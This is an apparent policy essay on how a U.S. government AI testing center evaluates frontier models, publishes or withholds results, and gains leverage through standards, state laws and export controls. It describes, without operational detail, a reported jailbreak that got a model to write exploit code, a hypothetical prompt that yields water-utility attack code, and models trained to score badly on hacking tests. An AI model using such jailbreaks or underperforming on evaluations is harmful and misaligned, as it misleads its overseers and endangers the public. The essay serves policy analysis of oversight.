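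Anyone could also check a successful attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that for an attack like the one on HAWK, the attacker can share the code and others can confirm that it recovers keys. Smaller speedups are harder to confirm. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert may have to judge whether the theorem says what it should. Some findings about models can be checked as directly as the HAWK attack. If a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, anyone with access to the same version can try it. But a tester who reports that a model cannot do something dangerous is reporting failed attempts. Confidence in AES also rests on failed attempts, but far more people have tried to break it, for much longer.

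The AES competition took almost five years and the post-quantum competition almost eight. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the Center in 2023 and runs the company Axiomatic AI, describes frontier AI as a process that "ships every six months" (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). At that rate, a review as long as the AES competition would end nine or ten releases too late.

Finally, publishing an attack on a candidate cipher did little harm, because hardly anyone relied on the cipher. In 2026, Anthropic likewise published its attack on HAWK and its lattice results, but withheld the weaknesses it found in cryptography that people were using. A prompt that gets a released model to help with a biological weapon belongs with those withheld weaknesses, at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

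### What the Center could open

A method for testing models can meet these conditions much better than a model can. For example, NIST could publish several ways of measuring hacking ability and invite people to defeat them using models with downloadable weights. Teams might train a model that is bad at hacking to score well, or one that is good at it to score badly. Anyone could download the altered model and check. The public comment period on NIST's draft guidance is useful, but it does not give people the same reason to look for failures. A method that survived might still fail on a more capable model, so NIST would have to keep the contest going. The gap between the models used in the contest and the most capable ones need not be large, though. Geo News cited some estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and developers have released many Chinese models for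 download.

The rest of an evaluation raises different questions about secrecy.

| Material | Best case for publishing | Best case for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and scoring rules | Outsiders can find mistakes and repeat the test on other models | Developers could tune a model to the test |
| Statistics and past results | Readers can see whether the tester treats companies alike | Developers might stop volunteering their models |
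| Reasons for a threshold | Experts can dispute a bad one before a model reaches it | Adversaries could infer what the government can detect |
| Test items | Only people who read the questions can spot bad ones | A model trained on them would score well without the ability |
| Hazardous detail | Defenders need it to fix what is vulnerable | Attackers could use it at once |
| Model weights | Outsiders could repeat every test | Nobody can recall them, and users could strip out the safeguards |

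Taylor wants the Center to publish a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified process. He rejects the objection that this would show adversaries what to evade, arguing that cryptography settled the matter decades ago, since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. That is a good argument for publishing methods, but not for publishing everything in the table. Cryptographers publish the algorithm but keep the key secret, and test items are more like keys because they lose their value once the people being tested know them.

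Unlike model weights, test items can be made public later with little risk. The Center could publish a set of questions after replacing them, leaving out any that would help an attacker, so that outsiders could check whether the old scores were meaningful. It could publish its reasons for a threshold much sooner, before any model came near that threshold. NIST did the equivalent for AES in 1997, settling its requirements in public before it received any entries.

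## How voluntary standards acquire force

Banks encrypt with AES even though NIST's standard binds only federal agencies, largely because the method is good, free and already part of the products they buy. Few NIST documents are adopted so easily. A developer that acts on a bad test result from the Center may have to delay a release, and the Center cannot punish a developer that does nothing. The Center therefore needs leverage, which here means any way a test result can change what a developer does, whether or not the tester can compel the change.

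NIST has usually gained leverage when someone with more power used a text it supplied. State legislatures, presidents, government buyers and other federal agencies have all used its texts, with very different results.

### States and their inspectors

NIST's handbook for fuel pumps and scales, Handbook 44, is the most successful example of a voluntary standard gaining legal force. NIST, then called the Bureau of Standards, convened the first National Conference on Weights and Measures in 1905 to reconcile the states' differing rules. State and local officials still vote at the conference on what goes into the handbook, while NIST gives technical advice and publishes the result. Many states' laws automatically adopt each new edition.

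The handbook contains numbers that an inspector can apply on the spot. When an inspector draws five gallons from a pump already in service, the reading may be wrong by at most six cubic inches, or about half of one percent. Another inspector or the pump's owner, using a calibrated can, should get nearly the same answer. Adoption is also easy to measure, because a state either has the handbook in its law or doesn't, and nearly all do. The accuracy of pumps in practice also depends on how many inspectors each state pays for.

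The officials who enforce the handbook also decide its contents, so NIST does not have to persuade them to enforce it. States have far fewer people who could test a frontier model.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to lead development of a voluntary framework for managing cyber risks to critical infrastructure, which the government divides into 16 sectors, such as banking, energy and water. NIST published the framework a year later, and in December 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role into law.

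According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), the framework has 108 desired outcomes under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One of them is that an organization analyzes suspicious events to understand the attackers' targets and methods. The organization writes down which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive". The framework is easy to accept but hard to check because it sets no minimum, so two companies can both use it honestly and end up with very different security.

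In May 2017, President Trump ordered the head of each federal agency to use the framework and to report on the agency's risks within 90 days. A year later, the Office of Management and Budget and the Department of Homeland Security judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. The order had not made those agencies secure, but it had produced a report on each one, which had not happened in any sector where the framework was voluntary.

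The Defense Department instead used contracts to require its suppliers to follow a related NIST document, Special Publication 800-171, which covers sensitive government information on private companies' computers. By June 2020, about 95 percent of the relevant contracts contained this requirement. But according to GAO, the department's inspector general found in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether suppliers complied. The department designed a certification program to check suppliers before awarding contracts, but did not begin phasing it in until November 2025.

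### What the audits could not find out

Congress told the GAO to review the framework regularly. GAO's February 2018 audit, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, found that none of the nine federal agencies responsible for the 16 sectors had measured how far companies were using the framework. Some companies lacked the money or skills to adopt it, and others had different priorities or existing rules to follow. Officials also said that information was hard to collect because the framework was voluntary.

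Two years later, two of the nine agencies had a method for measuring adoption and two more had started developing one, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). All 12 organizations the auditors interviewed used the framework at least partly and reported some benefit, but they were a selected group and cannot represent all 16 sectors. By the 2022 audit, agencies had determined adoption among at least some organizations in three sectors, taken first steps to do so in four, and taken no steps in the other nine.

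The figures that GAO collected in 2022, and in later updates to its earlier audits, are hard to generalize from.

| Sector | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 146 of 264 utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment had adopted the framework | The country has about 50,000 community water systems |
| Information technology | 63 of 100 small and medium-sized businesses used it | Only 100 businesses answered |
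| Energy | 71 percent of respondents used it, most of them alongside another model | The poll went to 145 experts at 77 companies |
| Hospitals | Respondents had adopted 70.7 percent of the framework | Hospitals with weak security may not have answered |
| Food and agriculture | Unknown as of January 2025 | Companies were unwilling to share information |

Evidence about the framework's effect is even weaker. The 146 water utilities reported carrying out 38 percent of its activities at their first assessment and 50 percent after two follow-ups. If the reports are accurate, the utilities improved, but they had volunteered and were receiving help from the Environmental Protection Agency. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the framework. Defense suppliers that went through a similar assessment more than once improved the practices it covered by an average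 of 42 percent, according to GAO, but that result has the same limitation.

The Department of Homeland Security came closer to measuring security itself. It scanned the networks of organizations enrolled in a free service and found that the number of flaws attackers were known to exploit fell between April 2022 and June 2023. But these organizations were following a shorter set of goals based partly on the framework, and they too had volunteered.

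More than twelve years after NIST published the framework, nobody knows what share of American critical infrastructure uses it, and the audits contain no estimate of how many attacks it has prevented. By February 2026 the Treasury Department still had not told the auditors what steps it had taken to measure improvements at financial companies. Treasury had said earlier that it could not compel the companies to answer, and that they were unlikely to adopt the framework unless their regulators required it.

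None of this proves the framework failed. Organizations had downloaded it about 1.6 million times by October 2021, and many foreign governments had adopted it. The users of a voluntary standard for frontier models would also be much easier to count, because only a handful of companies develop such models. But a count of companies that say they follow a standard would have the same weakness as most of the figures in the table, because someone would still have to check what the companies did.

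### A defense in court

Ohio rewards companies for using NIST's framework without requiring it. When hackers steal customers' data, the customers may sue the company for failing to take reasonable precautions. Under a 2018 Ohio law, the company can defeat such a claim by proving that it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to one of several recognized frameworks, including NIST's. When NIST revises its framework, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, but Connecticut's only protects companies from punitive damages.

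It is unclear how many companies improved their security because of these laws. Many lawsuits over stolen data end in settlements, so courts seldom decide whether a company's security program was good enough.

Colorado extended the idea to AI in 2024. Its AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's AI risk framework or a comparable one. The act never took effect, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

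The new law has no such defense, so following NIST's framework no longer protects companies in Colorado, though they may still find it useful. The law also drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to run a risk-management program, which EPIC, the privacy nonprofit, counted among the original act's important safety provisions.

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, argues that the loss of the defense matters less than it appears because the new duties are clearer. This seems right, and it limits how much force voluntary standards can gain from such a defense. Pointing to a recognized framework helps a company a lot when it is sued for lacking "reasonable care," but little when the law only requires it to give customers a notice, because anyone can see whether it did.

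Texas still appears to offer a defense. Its AI law took effect on January 1, 2026, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. A company that discovers a violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with another recognized framework. NIST can therefore change what protects a company in Texas by revising a voluntary document, which also gives the commerce secretary some influence over Texas law.

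The Ohio, Colorado and Texas defenses all depend on how a company manages its risks, not on how a model performed in a test.

### Voting machines and the smart grid

Congress combined testing with certification for voting machines. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, it passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which created the Election Assistance Commission. NIST's director chairs the committee that drafts guidelines for the machines, and NIST evaluates the private laboratories that want to test them. The commission adopts the guidelines, accredits the laboratories and certifies the machines. States decide whether to require any of this, and most now require at least part of it. A manufacturer that wants to sell widely therefore has a strong reason to submit its machines, though no federal law requires it to.

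The arrangement gave force to NIST's technical work but also made that work depend on the commission. The drafting committee delivered a major rewrite of the guidelines in August 2007. The commission lost its quorum in December 2010 and could not adopt new guidelines until it regained one in early 2015. It approved a limited update that March and a new version in February 2021, but did not certify the first system under the new version until 2025. Delays this long would be a bigger problem for AI testers than for election officials.

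Congress tried something similar for the smart grid, in which power plants, meters and appliances exchange data. In 2007 it told NIST to coordinate the technical standards. Once this work had led to "sufficient consensus", the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) was to start making the standards binding. On paper this arrangement was stronger than the one for voting machines, because the regulator would have to act.

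NIST put forward five families of international standards in October 2010. The standards themselves were hardly controversial. *Smart Regulation and Federalism for the Smart Grid* (Eisen, 2013) reports that major utilities already used them and that one utility executive ranked them among the industry's most mature. Yet nearly everyone who commented opposed making them binding. Some worried about cybersecurity, utilities complained that they made up only about a tenth of the NIST-led panel and could be outvoted, and state regulators feared losing power to FERC. NIST itself suggested that FERC could recommend its framework without mandating particular standards.

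Power Magazine's *FERC Declines Rulemaking, Tosses Smart Grid Interoperability Standards Back to NIST* reported that FERC found "insufficient consensus" in July 2011 and closed its case on the smart grid standards. FERC still called NIST's process the "best vehicle" for developing such standards.

Eisen argues that this refusal helped because it avoided a fight with the states and let an open process give the standards their credibility. He expected the states to rely on them eventually. Later events only partly support his view. In 2014 FERC made mandatory most of a batch of standards from an industry board but accepted five smart-grid standards only "informationally, as guidance", according to Energy Policy Update's *FERC Order 676-H adopts NAESB standards* (2014). The utilities' trade group had objected to making them enforceable.

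Eisen's argument applies better to smart grids than to dangerous AI models. A company that ignores a shared standard for meters may end up with meters that don't work with other equipment, so it has a commercial reason to comply. A developer that skips a test for biological risks can still sell a model that works.

### Testing what the government buys

The Center could use the government's buying power through its March 2026 memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA). The memorandum covers USAi, a platform where federal employees can try AI tools for chat, coding and summarizing documents. MeriTalk reported that the Center will help choose and interpret benchmarks and do some hands-on testing. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promises guidelines for assessing models before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring their performance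 afterwards.

These tests would take place before an agency starts using a model, but the public may have had it for months by then. For frontier models, the pre-deployment testing that matters most happens before public release. The tests would also mainly measure how well and how securely a model does office work, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at helping someone make a weapon.

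NIST's announcement mentions no minimum score and no requirement that agencies reject a model that does badly. GSA described the goal as helping agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. The memorandum could lead to something stronger, just as NIST's security requirements gained force once the Defense Department put them into contracts. For example, GSA could buy only from developers that give the Center access to major models before release. That would let the Center test a model's most dangerous abilities, but only if federal sales were worth enough for the developer to agree. The Defense Department's experience also suggests that GSA should decide from the start who will check compliance.

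### The state frontier laws

Three states have gone further than the federal government in regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will test for and manage catastrophic risks.

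California gives voluntary standards force by requiring large developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, and then to follow those frameworks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that promised in its framework to let the Center test every major model before release could therefore face a penalty for breaking that promise. But the developer decides what to promise, so it could leave out testing by the Center, or remove it later by publishing the change and a justification.

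The other way is through provisions in all three states' laws that let developers meet some of their obligations by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. For incident reports, California's law allows the state to accept federal guidance as well as federal law. A NIST document might therefore qualify if it matched requirements such as California's 15-day reporting deadline. Developers would then have a reason to want NIST to write one, because a single federal procedure would be simpler than three state ones. The test of equivalence matters because developers would also have a reason to want that procedure to be lenient.

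Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor doesn't need a federal standard to check whether a developer did what its framework promised, but would need something outside the framework to judge whether the promised tests were any good.

Congress may override the states' laws before this question is settled. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law by September, and states were passing more AI laws despite President Trump's warning not to (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies its law could matter well beyond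 the state, and early choices about what counts as an adequate test may be hard to reverse.

### Whether there is a standard to adopt

A standard is easiest for a state, buyer or auditor to use when it is written down, stable enough for a law or contract to cite, and specific enough for a third party to check. Handbook 44 meets all three conditions. The Cybersecurity Framework is written down and fairly stable but much harder to check, so the courts and buyers that rely on it have had to settle for evidence of a sensible process.

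No finished public standard exists for testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 when the Center released a draft on automated benchmarks, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The same month, NIST (2026) listed testing methods and metrics among the areas where AI standards were urgently needed. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline for a general standard, puts specific methods in an appendix, partly because some are immature. In February, an international network of ten government bodies, which the Center had founded, published its points of agreement and a list of open questions (NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*).

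NIST's most general draft is also the least suitable for a law to cite. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced in August, starts from the observation that requirements and methods vary a lot between fields. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework gives organizations a structured way to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This is sensible for a hospital and a bank that need different things from AI, but two auditors could follow the framework faithfully, test the same frontier model for different things and reach opposite conclusions.

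NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is closer to what the states need, because it concerns a particular danger. But it will still be open for comment when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

The NSA's benchmark has a threshold, but the benchmark is classified, so a state auditor cannot read it. The government released 132 pages of records about the federal framework in September after a lawsuit, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed it only "very partly". NIST's drafts are public but have no threshold, so neither agency has produced a text that Illinois's auditors could use as written.

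Some developers say they want common tests. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, called for shared measurements and incident-reporting protocols. This support makes agreement on a method more likely, though developers also have a stake in which method is chosen. Taylor wants testing tools to include formal reasoning checks and to be developed alongside the systems they test.

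Stability will be the hardest condition to meet. Six cubic inches remains a good limit because a gallon doesn't change, while a set of test questions loses its value once models can answer all of them. NIST could avoid part of this problem by standardizing the test procedure but not the questions. The standard could specify which version of a model the developer must supply, whether its safeguards are on, how long the tester gets, how many attempts the model is allowed and what the report must contain. An auditor could check each of these requirements, and they could stay the same when the questions change. Meeting such a standard would prove only that a model was properly tested, not that it was safe. But California could accept that proof as evidence, and GSA could require it in a contract, before anyone agrees on how much risk is too much.

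## Industry cooperation, and what happens to it when other agencies can punish

A standard could specify which version of a model a developer must supply and how long the tester gets with it. For now, the Center gets only what developers agree to give it. This is a weakness, but people who want the tests to stay at NIST can argue that companies show more to a tester that cannot punish them. Because a deep test depends on what companies show, a tester with the power to punish would learn less.

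Deep tests largely depend on developers, since only they can supply an unreleased model or a version of it without safeguards. A law could compel a developer to hand these over, but it could hardly compel engineers to volunteer their concerns. But outsiders can find some flaws without this help. In June 2026, the government acted against two Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon, not government testers, reported a way around the safeguards.

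Whether companies show more to a tester without enforcement powers is harder to check, because the United States has never tried one with them for AI. Congress made a similar assumption about buildings when it protected safety information that people volunteered to investigators. But AI developers may also cooperate to avoid stricter oversight. The Center announced three of its agreements a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The negotiations must have started before those reports, but a company that expects mandatory testing has a good reason to show that voluntary testing works.

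The argument also depends on nobody else punishing a company for what the tester finds. The Bureau of Standards could not penalize Jess Ritchie, but the Post Office stopped his mail based on the bureau's tests. A company deciding what to show the Center has to consider every agency that might see the result.

### What the agreements provide

The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and access to major new models before and after release. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for the same kind of access.

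The newer agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that the Center convenes from different agencies. This makes sense because NIST has few experts on nuclear weapons or foreign hackers, but it also means that officials from agencies with powers of their own may learn what a test found. NIST did not mention any limit on how those officials may use the findings.

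Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement mentions a duty to delay a release, to fix what the Center finds or to give the Center a minimum amount of time. In May, NIST wrote only of "voluntary product improvements". Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported on May 11 that the Commerce Department had taken down its 2026 announcement, but the text is now on NIST's website.

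### Why companies join

The most obvious benefit to companies of cooperating is access to government expertise. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not do tests "tied to national security and public safety" on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A company that wants to know whether its model reveals dangerous information about weapons needs help from people who know what is secret.

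A company can also cite a government test in public. When Anthropic brought its models back after the June dispute, it said publicly that the Center's researchers had tested the models' safeguards and found them extremely strong. That endorsement would be more convincing if outsiders knew what the tests involved. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wanted the Center to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

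Companies also hope that federal testing will replace state rules. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California's governor to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed either a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency or the European Union's code of practice (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He argued that states could not do tests that need sensitive information and national-security expertise.

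He was probably right about the states' expertise, but the proposal would have given companies a large benefit in return for very little. As far as the public descriptions show, a developer could sign an agreement with the Center, ignore every finding and still comply with the agreement. California would have accepted that agreement in place of duties its attorney general could enforce. The state's later law, SB 53, accepts only substantially equivalent federal standards.

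The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the Center "the right institutional home within government" for this work. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the group praised the Center for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis" and argued that the federal government should lead the evaluation of frontier models. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* went further, proposing that the Center become the government's primary institution for frontier safety. The day before, President Trump had signed an order giving the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA).

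NIST's announcements describe no procedure for leaving. Because the Center cannot demand a model, a company could in practice leave by not sending its next model. A developer that had promised such tests in its California safety framework would have to justify dropping them, and customers might ask why it had left. Until June 2026, these were the main drawbacks of leaving.

### Thirty days and a disclaimer

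Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, directs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning those above the NSA's classified threshold. Under section 3(b), a developer may give the government access to such a model "for a period of up to 30 days". An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

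The order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, although people usually describe it as 30 days before public release. The public might get the model much later. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part.

The disclaimer in section 3(c) is that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. It applies only to that section, and section 5 leaves intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Federal Register text therefore left open the possibility that the government could stop a release if officials found the power to do so elsewhere, and the Commerce Department found such a power ten days later.

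### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department includes both NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. BIS can send a company a private "is informed" letter that immediately requires it to get a license to export a particular product. BIS has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners who defend computer networks. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration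 officials about a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards).

The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

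A senior official blamed Anthropic, saying its response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the Amazon test Fable found a number of software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them, but that every other model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

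On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

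Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", but OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

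### What part the Center played

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that the Center, another part of Commerce, does the assessing. S&P Global (2026) also reported him saying that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that license applications get, and that the law did not require that review.

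If Kessler meant that the Center's assessment led to the letter, a tester without power over companies supplied the grounds for taking two products off the market. But he may only have been describing how Commerce normally divides the work. Anthropic's account fits the second reading better. It wrote that the Center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If they thought that about the old safeguards, their assessment is unlikely to have led to the letter.

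Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting the Center's view this way. It also did not say when the tests on the old safeguards took place, so they could have been after June 12. The Center's later work seems to have helped Anthropic, because Commerce lifted the controls after the Center tested the new classifier.

Companies can therefore draw two opposite lessons about the Center from the events of June. Amazon's report would have reached the government even if Anthropic had never shown the Center anything, so keeping quiet would not have protected Anthropic. The government's testers already knew the model, which may have shortened the dispute. But Anthropic still received a letter with a 90-minute deadline, even though it had worked with the Center for almost two years and had given notice of the release. The secretary who signed the letter also oversees NIST and therefore the Center.

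### Whether Commerce had the power

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered every foreign person in every country.

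It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had told companies the opposite about other software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of technology. The best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering a program, and export rules do not treat the mere possibility of reverse-engineering as a release.

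Law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing in the online legal publication Lawfare, was less dismissive, finding the legal basis "at least" plausible on its face. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. The next company to get a letter still won't know whether the letter is lawful, and will have to obey it in the meantime.

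### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argued in detail that frontier models now need a license in all but name, because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step created a licensing regime, Conner argued, but the steps together amounted to one because OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic.

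The officials' statements support him. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported Lutnick's announcement that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. According to a source, he had also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The framework is hardly voluntary, since Kessler, the head of export enforcement, warned in his July testimony that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that ignored the process in the June order.

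Defenders of the administration can cite the disclaimer. Just Security, another online legal publication, also argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That may be true of a formal rule, but it does not help a company that gets a polite request, because the company has no order to challenge and might receive a letter if it refuses.

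A stronger reply is that June was an emergency. The framework was unfinished, two unusually capable models arrived within weeks of each other, and the restrictions were short. OpenAI described the limited preview as a "short-term step", and a source told Axios that the government had intervened because of what GPT-5.6 could do, not because it had adopted a stricter approach. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that if Fable's safeguards were easy to break, the risk could be large enough that it would prompt intervention in other technologies. Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But even if the government had a good reason to require approval, a company still needed it.

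Some critics thought the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic rather than following a policy. The Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" in February, after a dispute over military use of its models. The request to OpenAI only partly answers the question of whether Anthropic was being singled out, though Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought it had answered it. Both companies had to wait for approval, but only Anthropic had to withdraw products that people were already using.

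The label fits June and early July well. Whether it still fits depends on a framework that the government finished in August and has mostly kept secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the Center because it has tested models jointly with its British counterpart.

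This secrecy may discourage cooperation more than an ordinary license would. A license applicant can read the conditions and prepare for them, but a developer that doesn't know which finding will get its model blocked has reason to worry about all of them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, said in June that nobody, including the administration, "knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based".

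### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose that seven days before a planned release, the Center finds a short prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The model then writes working code to attack the control systems of water utilities. Events might go as follows:

1. The Center repeats the test and gives the developer the prompt and the results. It can suggest fixes and test them, but a week may be too short. Anthropic spent about two weeks in June on a single, narrow technique.
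2. The developer decides whether to delay, release the model to a few customers or go ahead. No published term of the agreements obliges it to wait. If its California framework rules out such a release, the state attorney general can seek a penalty, probably long afterwards.
3. The Center tells the director of NIST and the commerce secretary. Officials from other agencies may know already if they took part in the test. The Center could also urge the developer in public to wait, but it would have to protect trade secrets, and describing the flaw would help attackers.
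4. The White House asks the developer to hold the model back. It needs no legal power to ask.
5. The NSA's director may find that the model crosses the cyber threshold. This invites the developer to share the model early and choose trusted partners with the government, but it does not block the release. If the danger were biological, the threshold would not apply at all.
6. BIS sends a letter requiring a license for foreign users. The developer could still release the model to Americans if it had a way to check who they were.
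7. The developer complies, or sues and asks a court to suspend the letter.

Export controls, the strongest power on this list, fit the problem badly. An American could attack a water utility as easily as a foreigner could, and a letter like the one in June would also lock out the developer's foreign engineers, who might be the people repairing the flaw. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* also objects that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods.

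Cooperation depends most on how much time the developer has between the first step and the sixth. If it expects time to make repairs, it gains by bringing the model in early, because early testing leaves more time for them. If it expects a letter the same evening, it has a reason to send the model late, or to send a version less likely to cause alarm. The commerce secretary could promise developers a fixed period to fix any flaw the Center finds before BIS acts, except when an attack seems imminent. That would not require a new law, though the next secretary could withdraw the promise.

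### How to tell whether cooperation changed

On the day Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised the government more cooperation. It offered earlier access to important models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing. If Anthropic keeps these promises, the Center could test its models more deeply than before, and the threat of punishment will have increased access, contrary to the argument for a weak tester. But Anthropic made the promises to a government that had just shut down its best products, so they are better evidence of what it was willing to hand over than of how frank it will be.

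Several kinds of evidence would help to show what happened across the industry.

| Evidence | Sign that cooperation rose | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies with agreements | More companies sign | A company can sign and share little |
| Time between delivery and release | The Center gets models earlier | Releases may be late for other reasons |
| Versions supplied | More come with safeguards removed | The Center may be asking for them more often |
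| Problems that developers report unasked | Reports come sooner and include near-misses | More capable models may have more problems |
| Limits on sharing results with other agencies | Companies do not ask for new ones | The agreements are not public |

Companies' unprompted reports of problems would be the most informative measure of cooperation, because fear of punishment should reduce them first. A company can hand over every model on time without disclosing any doubts about its models. Fewer reports could also mean that models are safer, so the Center would have to compare the reports with the problems that it and outside researchers found independently.

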